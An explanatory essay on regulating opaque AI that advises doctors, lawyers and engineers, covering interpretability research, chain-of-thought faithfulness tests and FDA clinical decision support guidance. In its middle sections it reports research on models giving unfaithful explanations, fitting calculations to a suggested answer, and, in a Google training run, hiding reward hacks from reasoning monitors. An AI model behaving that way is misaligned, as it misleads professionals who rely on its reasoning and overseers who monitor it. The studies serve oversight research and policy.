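# Regulating AI as a black box: opaque systems that advise doctors, lawyers and engineers

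## What "black box" means and how professional advice is regulated

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Many of the AI products that doctors, lawyers and engineers now consult fit this description. They run on generative models, which produce new text, code or images in response to open-ended requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Firms that sell to professionals therefore tend to build on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model.

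Suppose a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer each consult such a product. The doctor asks whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a certain drug, the lawyer asks whether a court would enforce a clause in a lease, and the engineer asks what size of steel beam will carry a given floor. The three products have different names and sellers but run on the same foundation model. Within seconds, each professional receives a few well-written paragraphs that recommend a course of action and give reasons for it. Neither the professionals nor the boards that license them can see how the model arrived at the recommendation, or whether the stated reasons played any part in it.

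Older advisory software was often easier to follow. *Artificial Professional Advice* (Haupt 2019) describes a common form of clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The doctor enters the patient's data, and the program compares them with a threshold and recommends intervening if the patient has crossed it. The thresholds come from medical research and evidence-based guidelines, so a doctor can look up the guideline to see why the program recommended a treatment, whereas no such document explains a foundation model's recommendations.

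### How a model turns a request into text

The software first cuts the doctor's question into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights w₁ to wₙ, the strengths of its connections, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function f, giving f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one of these pieces, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next piece. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

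The weights come from training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. In a later stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. They do not write in rules about specific subjects such as kidneys or leases. Many recent models also produce step-by-step written reasoning before the answer. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as the answer, and only experiments can establish whether it is a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that produced the output.

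Someone who obtained the complete list of a model's weights would have billions of numbers but no readable reason for its advice. The model uses the same weights to answer doctors, lawyers and engineers, and no single weight stands for a drug or a rule of contract law. Haupt quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who explains that what a network detects in one layer has meaning only in combination with what it detects in the others. If developers retrain the network on the same data from a different random starting point, its inner layers will pick out different features and the new version may work equally well, so there is no single correct set of hidden factors to find.

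The companies that build the models have every weight and still face this difficulty. Anthropic, an AI developer, writes of large language models on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Two leading groups in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, have recently moved away from seeking a complete account. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes do not prove that full understanding is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons include an urgent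 need to investigate models that have already misbehaved.

Some tools give a partial view of what happens inside a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved method for reading out some of the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. A researcher using such a tool might learn that the model represented kidney failure while answering the doctor, but the doctor would still not know whether the recommended dose was right.

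### Secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and scale

A system can be opaque for three reasons: the company keeps the details of its model secret, the user lacks the technical knowledge to understand them, or the computation is too large for anybody to follow. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw on a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell to make the point that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system. The source of opacity matters to regulators because their most familiar remedy, ordering disclosure, works well only against secrecy.

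The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models. Companies usually defend this secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk that people who know how a system works will game it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reply that these arguments can also mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. They point out that disclosure can be staged, partial, mediated or limited to certain audiences, and conclude that much less secrecy is justified than people commonly assume. For example, a medical regulator could study a company's test results on kidney patients in confidence. Those results would be useful, but they would not explain why the system gave a particular doctor a particular answer.

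More documents may not help users much if they lack technical knowledge. Developers already publish model cards, which report how a model performed on various tests, but Coglianese and Crum (2025) observe in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that ordinary consumers find many of them hard to understand. Training would help, as would an expert who could interpret the material for them. Similarly, Haupt points out that supervision of AI is useful only if the supervisor is qualified to do it. Her example of an unqualified supervisor is a licensed physician who knows nothing about technology. The necessary level of understanding may vary within a profession, so she does not conclude that every clinician must become a computer scientist.

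Disclosure achieves very little when a system is very large. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because a competent person would never have time to examine all the connections, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human could understand them. They hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. The claim that these systems are opaque in principle is more debatable, because interpretability researchers can already recover some of what a model represents. The distinction makes no practical difference to a doctor with a patient waiting.

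*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, describes significant limits to transparency and explanation as remedies in medicine, law and financial advice. It instead proposes contestable systems, which, roughly speaking, let professionals question and challenge an output.

### What generative models add

A program that classifies tumours on scans is opaque too, but it has one job, and a regulator can test how well it does that job. Coglianese and Crum compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife whose owner may use it in ways the maker never imagined. The doctor in the example could then ask the same product for a letter to an insurer or a summary of a trial. Slight changes in the wording of a request can also change the response, and no list of test questions covers everything users will type.

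The software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers at different times. One correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the next will be correct than it would be for a program that applies a fixed threshold. Some answers may contain hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist.

The product can also change without any action by its seller. Developers keep updating their models after release, so a firm that has built a legal or medical tool on another company's model may have tested a version that is no longer in use. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, replacing the old version before anybody has fully reviewed it.

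### Why the law regulates professional advice

Haupt's explanation of professional regulation starts from the difference in knowledge between adviser and client. People consult a doctor or a lawyer because they need to make an important decision and don't know enough to make it alone. This also makes it hard for them to judge the advice, so they have to trust the adviser. The law supports that trust in several ways. A licence signals in advance that the adviser is competent. Fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone in a position of trust, require the adviser to act with care and in the client's interest. Malpractice law makes the adviser liable for harm from advice that falls below the profession's standard. The United States constitution makes it difficult for government to regulate speech according to its content, but a professional who gives bad advice cannot plead free speech as a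 defence.

Haupt argues that regulators should ask what AI changes in this relationship between people before they write new rules for the technology. In her view, the existing framework works for most uses, and the hardest case is machine-learning software that advises a patient with no professional in between. She openly assumes that the human remains the professional for the time being. She was writing in 2019, three years before ChatGPT brought generative models into general use, and her argument depends more on that assumption now than it did then.

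### Licensing, product approval and liability

Regulators and courts can control professional advice in three ways: by licensing the adviser, approving the product, or imposing liability after harm. Each has different requirements for giving reasons.

Licensing depends on a person who can account for a decision. A board that doubts a doctor's treatment can summon the doctor, hear the explanation and, if it is poor, suspend the licence. In a companion article, *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt points out that this threat keeps human professionals to the standard but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves. She would place the obligations on the professional who uses the system, and would require the system itself to be licensed in advance where it gives advice without supervision. But a professional who cannot explain the system's advice may struggle to meet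 those obligations. The American Bar Association's model rules expect lawyers to exercise "independent professional judgment", which a lawyer who can only repeat what the software said about a lease has not done. Some commentators whom Haupt cites think that blind reliance on software may breach that duty.

Product approval requires less explanation, at least in theory. An agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, can set a level of performance and test whether a product reaches it without knowing how the product works. Coglianese and Crum accept that such standards may work where a foundation model does one well-defined task, such as checking citations. But a restaurant, in their example, might use a model to take orders and then let it answer questions about life-threatening allergies, a risk the earlier test doesn't cover. If an agency knew why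 a model gave correct answers in the cases it had tested, it could judge whether the model would do so in others. Without that knowledge, its evidence covers little beyond the tested cases. Coglianese and Crum think detailed rules on how to build a model would work even less well, because regulators could never know enough to write them. They favour requiring firms to identify and manage the risks of their own products.

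Liability applies after someone has been harmed, so the regulator doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. In a medical malpractice case, the court compares the doctor's conduct with customary care. Haupt notes that custom can protect a doctor even when nobody can fully explain why a treatment works. She also quotes a researcher on Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system at Duke University Hospital, who remarked that the human body is a black box too. This is a serious objection to requiring complete explanations of AI, since medicine has never met that standard. But doctors can usually cite other support for a treatment, such as a trial or an accepted guideline. Drawing on the legal scholar Nicholson Price, Haupt raises the unsettled question of whether knowing that an algorithm is reliable would be enough to protect a doctor from liability. It is harder to say what the evidence of reliability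 covers for a model that takes open-ended requests and changes between versions than for a drug tested on a known group of patients.

A claim against the software's maker faces other obstacles. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, found that US courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors, lawyers and engineers. Haupt suggests that product liability, the law on defective goods, might take over as systems become more autonomous. American law has two main tests for a defective design: whether the product meets an ordinary consumer's expectations, and whether its risks outweigh its usefulness. Neither test requires the maker to explain an individual answer. The injured person must still show what caused the harm, and Coglianese and Crum list several parties who might be responsible: the developer of the foundation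 model, the source of its training data, the firm that adapted it, and the user who applied it badly.

All three levers leave much of the work to the professional who receives the advice. Without an explanation of how the model produced the advice, that person can still do output checking, which means testing by independent means whether the advice is right. The doctor can compare the dose with a pharmacy reference, the lawyer can read the cases in a legal database, and the engineer can recalculate the load on the beam. Output checking takes time and expertise. Coglianese and Crum expect an accomplished lawyer to notice an invented case, but not a prisoner acting without a lawyer.

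Automation bias and deskilling make output checking less dependable. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, either by following bad advice or by missing what the system did not flag. It can affect even a competent professional who would have caught the error if the software had not offered an answer first. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automated help. An engineer who has let software size every beam for several years may still intend to check the results but may no longer be able to tell when they are wrong.

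## Whether a model's own explanation shows how it reached its advice

A professional who doubts a model's advice can ask for its reasons, which takes less effort than output checking, and the model will nearly always give some. The doctor in the earlier example might read that the drug is unsafe because failing kidneys clear it too slowly. That may be true of the drug even if it isn't why the model gave its advice. Perhaps the doctor's question mentioned a colleague's opinion, and the model would have given the opposite advice if the colleague had held the opposite opinion. The doctor can look up the pharmacology, but only an experiment on the model can show whether the colleague's opinion determined the advice.

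### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers run such experiments by planting the influence themselves. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known one in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The model first answers a multiple-choice question with nothing added. It then gets the same question with a hint, for example that an expert favours option C. If the answer moves to C from something else, the researchers conclude that the hint changed it. They keep only these cases and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint:

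faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 39%. In most of these cases, then, a reader would have found only other grounds for the answer. The unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader cannot assume that a longer explanation is more candid.

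Both models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 and several that were current at the start of 2026. The 498 questions covered academic and professional subjects and graduate-level science, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Hints given in words changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor predictor of a model's rate, since two models with 32 billion weights each differed by almost 25 percentage points.

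The type of hint also mattered, as did the method of deciding what counted as an acknowledgement. In Young's main method, another AI model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method counted any reasoning that contained certain telltale phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three AI models.

| Hint in the question | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
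|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint closest to professional practice, where doctors often mention a consultant's diagnosis and lawyers what the client hopes to hear. It was also among the hints that changed answers most often. The two methods give very different results for this hint, probably because a model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, as if the opinion had made no difference. A rule requiring models to disclose such influences would have to specify whether a mention is enough.

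These percentages are uncertain. Young compared the AI judges with each other, not with human readers. Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance, because a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes choose the hinted option without using the hint, and the test then counts it as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum faithfulness rate would therefore also have to specify the hints, the judge and the model version. Even at the higher rate, the model did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of its changed answers.

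Professionals learn even less from a product that shows only the final answer, because it hides most of the model's acknowledgements of what influenced it. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that they were told to select one answer and were not asked what had influenced them.

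Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. A comparable case in medicine would be a model that agreed drug A is safer than drug B, agreed in another conversation that B is safer than A, and gave a plausible argument for both. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

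Published comparisons suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative in the leading closed models of late 2026. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The design of the models may contribute to this. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. The written text may therefore cover a smaller part of the computation, but this doesn't establish that the new models' explanations are false more often.

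### What researchers can read inside a model

The hint test infers an influence from a change in the answer, whereas interpretability researchers try to observe the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model typically responds to many unrelated things, so the team built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million "features". Many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or high blood pressure. For a given question, the team drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and the connections between them. Because the graph describes the replacement, they then tested it on the original model by suppressing a group of features and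 checking whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

One question was the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers then traced how the model produced 95 in this longer exchange and found the same features active as before.

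Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how a model learns. Training adjusts the weights until the model gets sums right, by whatever method works, but the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. On this account, a model can give an unfaithful explanation without intending to deceive. The mismatch does not matter to an engineer who needs only the total, but it could mislead one who relies on the explanation to predict how the model will handle a harder problem. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but combining an estimate with a memorised last digit may not.

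The model's explanation was more accurate in the medical example, where the diagnosis it stated did contribute to its advice. The researchers described a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a clinician should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed strongly to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active although the word did not appear in the question, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure had done most to activate them. Features for disorders of the bile system, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were more weakly active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased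 appetite, a common symptom of bile system disorders.

Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and a more ambiguous one was less reassuring. A man of 45 had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model recommended asking about chest pain and gave an orderly list of the heart conditions it could indicate. The graph contained features for heart failure, with clear links to the man's symptoms, and features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, with only weak links to them. The researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, as a doctor would. A clinician reading the model's explanation would have had no reason to doubt that it had.

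The same team also found a model working backwards from a suggested answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said that a person had done it by hand and got 4. The model cannot work out that cosine directly. The graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. When the calculation instead used a square root that the model could compute, it reached the correct answer whatever they suggested. An engineer who tells the software what beam size to expect could similarly receive a calculation built to reach that size, most plausibly when the model can't do the true calculation.

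These methods are far from routine use. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their graphs do not explain how the model decides which parts of a question to attend to, so the researchers could not show why it had used the suggested answer of 4. In the cosine example, they already had a good idea of what they would find, but someone investigating an unknown fault would not. A trained reader needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and checking it takes longer. The team warns that its method would very possibly miss a computation that matters for safety, and that its medical example does not justify trusting a model's answers without a human expert.

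Later tools are quicker to apply but give the user less information about causes. The method that Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved in October 2026 relies on Jacobians, tables showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The earlier version averaged these tables over many positions in a text, including some that contributed mostly noise. The new one groups similar internal states, fits a separate table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Someone would still have to suppress or alter those steps to establish how much they affected a particular answer, which suits an inquiry into a serious accident better than a consultation.

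### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Evidence from Google suggests that it could backfire if regulators demand better explanations from models because nobody can routinely look inside them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

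The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the characteristics of solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and a reviewer relying on the written reasoning would have missed those unmentioned shortcuts. Anyone who tracked only the drop in shortcut language would have thought the penalty was working.

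A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training favours either. In this run, the model learned to write about them less. In a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Models can also come to leave shortcuts out of their reasoning when training does not penalise the reasoning. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for outcomes and the models came to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

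If a medical regulator approved advisory products only when reviewers rated their explanations as clear, complete and free of improper influences, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models for high ratings. A model that had followed a consultant's mistaken opinion could earn a good rating by citing a guideline and not mentioning the opinion. Its advice would be no better, and its explanation would no longer include the sentence that might have exposed the problem to the regulator. Any legal duty to explain carries the same risk if the authorities judge compliance by how the explanation reads.

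It would be safer to score only the advice, not the reasoning. A regulator could require companies to keep the reasoning unedited for inspection and could run hint tests using hints the developer has not seen. Developers might still train their models to mention planted hints, so the regulator would have to keep changing the hints. It would also need to keep its tests up to date. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any current model as of October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

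### Where written reasoning is still useful

Reasoning that leaves something out can still expose a fault that the answer conceals. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* shows this for programming. The researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning that o3-mini, a stronger AI model, wrote during coding tasks, and look for shortcuts. This can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and the reviewer need not be as capable as the system it reviews. The paper also reports that making such a monitor part of the training reward produced better-behaved models as long as the training pressure was low. This qualifies the lesson from Google, though a regulator would find it hard to know how much pressure a developer had applied.

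Young describes an earlier study in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others. The steps are probably most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without writing them out. There are presumably fewer such problems as models get better at solving them internally.

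Written steps are also useful when a professional can check each one separately. If the model sets out the load on a beam, the span, the bending force and the required strength, an engineer can verify every line. This is a form of output checking, and it works even if the model reached its answer by another route, as with 36 + 59, because the steps only need to be correct. Young mentions a stronger arrangement, by Lyu and colleagues, in which the model translates a question into a computer program that then produces the answer. The answer does follow from the program, and although the translation may be wrong, an engineer or a pharmacist can read the program and check it. This arrangement suits structural calculations and drug doses much better than predicting whether a court would find a clause in a lease unreasonable.

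The reader has weaker evidence on questions of judgement. Lindsey and colleagues cite research on clinical cases in which a model's incorrect diagnoses were more likely than its correct ones to come with noticeable reasoning errors that a physician could potentially spot. Researchers have separately tested whether doctors do spot them. A visible error is a good reason to distrust the advice, though finding none is only mildly reassuring. An explanation's failure to mention an influence is also hard to interpret. Young summarises an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

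Investigators at AI companies use a model's written reasoning as one piece of evidence among several. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes reading what a model wrote, treating it cautiously because it may not reflect the model's actual reasoning, and then observing how the behaviour changes in similar runs. A doctor whose question mentioned a colleague's opinion can do a crude version of this without access to the model's workings. The doctor deletes the opinion, asks again in a new conversation, and repeats both versions a few times to allow for random variation. If the recommendation consistently changes when the opinion is missing, the opinion influenced it, whatever reasons the model gave.

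## The US rule that doctors must be able to review the basis of software advice

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. For software to qualify, its developer must, among other things, intend it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. US law does not expect the doctor to know what happened inside the model.

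Developers may still sell software that fails the test, but it counts as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require them to obtain clearance or approval first. The Act therefore relies on doctors to check the exempt software and allows the FDA to check the rest.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the Act. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. It does not bind developers, who may satisfy the Act in other ways, but it shows them which products the agency intends to regulate.

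### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a diagnostic test or a sensor. A program that reads CT scans or heart traces is a device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers directly is a device.
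4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria classify software by its inputs. In the FDA's examples, one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. A program can analyze a radiologist's written report and still be exempt, but not if it analyzes the scan. These distinctions have little to do with opacity, since a program that applies a simple formula to a heart trace is a device, while a language model that uses only a doctor's notes might be exempt.

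The FDA takes the third criterion to mean that software may inform or influence a doctor's judgment but not replace or direct it. The fourth criterion matters most for a black box. Its wording concerns the software's purpose, not doctors' behavior, so a product could meet it even if most users never opened the supporting material. Only experiments can show how often doctors catch bad advice.

### What the doctor must be able to review

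One of the FDA's examples resembles the question about a patient with failing kidneys. A program reads the diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's medical record, then lists treatment options drawn from practice guidelines. To meet the fourth criterion, the developer supplies four kinds of information.

The labelling states the software's intended use, including which professionals and patients it is for. It also lists the inputs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and the data quality the program needs. A plain-language account describes the method, the data behind it and the studies that validated it. The doctor should be able to judge from this account whether the patients in the data resemble their own, and whether the program performs unevenly or remains untested in some groups. The output shows how the patient's details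 match the guideline criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

Most of this concerns sources and evidence, so the "basis" of a recommendation is roughly what a doctor would cite to a colleague who questioned it. For the method, the FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, such as expert panels, statistical modelling or "AI/ML techniques". It makes the same recommendations for complex and proprietary software as for simple programs. A developer can therefore keep the weights secret, and be unable to explain them, as long as the doctor can consult the dated guideline, the studies and the validation results.

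In another example, a program suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, using an algorithm that its developer trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent and the users have suitable training, but the FDA still classes the program as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which information the program takes from the record. Nor has the developer described the training and validation data well enough for the doctor to judge whether the results apply more widely. The doctor also cannot find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

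The developer of a simple scoring formula can read those variables off the formula. With a language model, researchers use the hint experiments to try to identify them, and the model's own explanation often leaves them out. The FDA does not ask for the computation, but a developer who takes the mammogram example seriously still has to find a way to explain the model's output faithfully.

### Why urgent decisions fail the test

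The FDA does not accept that a doctor can review the basis of advice in an emergency, however much information the software supplies. A program that searches a patient's record for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm counts as a medical device. So does one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, although the agency would not enforce its device rules against a similar program that estimates the risk of future events without that time limit. Likewise, software that assigns patients with low back pain to a treatment pathway can avoid enforcement if the pain is chronic, but not if it is acute and follows an injury.

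The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the evidence, even if the software cites it. It also thinks automation bias increases because the doctor cannot adequately consider other information. It therefore concludes that the doctor would be relying primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm commentary, describes this part of the guidance as controversial. Physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and the only evidence the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which is weak support for a claim about medicine. The point about time doesn't depend on that article, since nobody can assess a clinical trial while a patient is having a stroke.

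Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A doctor choosing a treatment for that afternoon would have time to read a guideline but probably not the trials behind it.

Software for urgent decisions can still be sold if it is classed as a medical device, but the FDA can first demand evidence of how well it works, such as how many cases of sepsis an alarm catches and how many false alerts it raises. For an opaque alarm, this evidence may be a better check than having doctors review the basis of its advice.

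### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The 2026 guidance replaced a version from September 2022 that had many critics. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, a post on an insurer's blog, Senator Bill Cassidy objected in April 2024 that the 2022 version deviated unacceptably from the Cures Act. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But Covington and Cooley both found that the revision kept most of the agency's approach. The table draws on their comparisons.

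| Subject | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | A device, because the FDA expected a list of options | No enforcement where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Not eligible for lenient treatment | Eligible in several examples |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third criterion, on supporting the professional | Fail mainly the fourth, on reviewing the basis |
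| Information about a patient | What people commonly discuss in a clinical conversation | Also other relevant information that accepted sources support |

Urgent decisions were only partly moved from the third criterion to the fourth. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, some of the remaining wording means that software for such decisions still fails the third criterion as well, which may be an oversight. The move has little practical effect because software must meet all four criteria.

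The new treatment of single recommendations matters more. Under the 2022 version, developers seemed to have to offer several options for every patient, even where good practice left only one. Covington traces this to the weight the FDA placed on the plural "recommendations" in the Act. The agency has kept that interpretation but added enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives one recommendation when only one is appropriate. Cooley describes this software as potentially exempt, but the wording of the guidance supports Covington's narrower reading. The software still fails the third criterion, and a future commissioner could reverse the enforcement policy with new guidance and no change in the law.

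The FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. This gap matters when the model is opaque. A doctor shown three drugs in order of preference will probably compare them, but a doctor shown only one can't tell which others the model evaluated, if any, unless the supporting material covers the alternatives.

### The antibiotic example

The FDA describes a program that uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics to recommend one approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider. These inputs are all ordinary medical information, so the program meets the criteria on inputs. Recommending a single drug would normally count as a treatment directive, but the agency would not enforce the rules if no other drug was clinically appropriate.

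The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The software would need to show, for instance, the current treatment guideline, how the recent hospital stay affected the recommendation, and a warning if the record did not list earlier antibiotics. If the patient might have sepsis and needed treatment within the hour, the FDA would probably consider the decision time-critical and would no longer treat the software leniently.

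If the developer now adds spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, and the program uses them to diagnose the bacterial infection, the FDA intends to regulate the program as a device. Spectroscopy data are a signal, and software that analyses a signal fails the first criterion. Better citations or a clearer explanation would not restore the exemption.

The outcome would probably be different if a laboratory identified the bacterium with an authorised test and the program read only the written report. The FDA generally treats such test results as medical information when people use them in line with the test's labelling. The doctor might receive the same recommendation either way, but here the software would start from a finding that someone can look up and question, instead of interpreting the raw signal itself.

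### A language model that cites its sources

Suppose the kidney doctor's product runs on an opaque language model and searches a library of guidelines and drug labels before it answers. It advises a lower dose and links each statement to a passage in the library.

The case for exempting the kidney product rests on another of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by analysing outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The program meets the fourth criterion because the doctor learns how the developer selected the studies, can identify the full reports, and sees a short summary of each study's strength. It also shows the basis for the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on the drug labels. None of this requires explaining the computation. The kidney product could likewise display the test result it used,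 the relevant passage in the label and a note that the record contains no recent potassium level, so that the doctor could read the label and decide.

A very similar product fails this requirement, so the FDA classes it as a device. It ranks approved treatments for depression from a database of studies and clearly identifies the patient information it uses, but the doctor cannot obtain the full study reports. The program also does not identify the studies most relevant to the patient or point out the warnings on the treatments' labels. A language model would have one of these defects if it linked only to abstracts, and another if it cited ten papers without indicating which of them included patients with failing kidneys.

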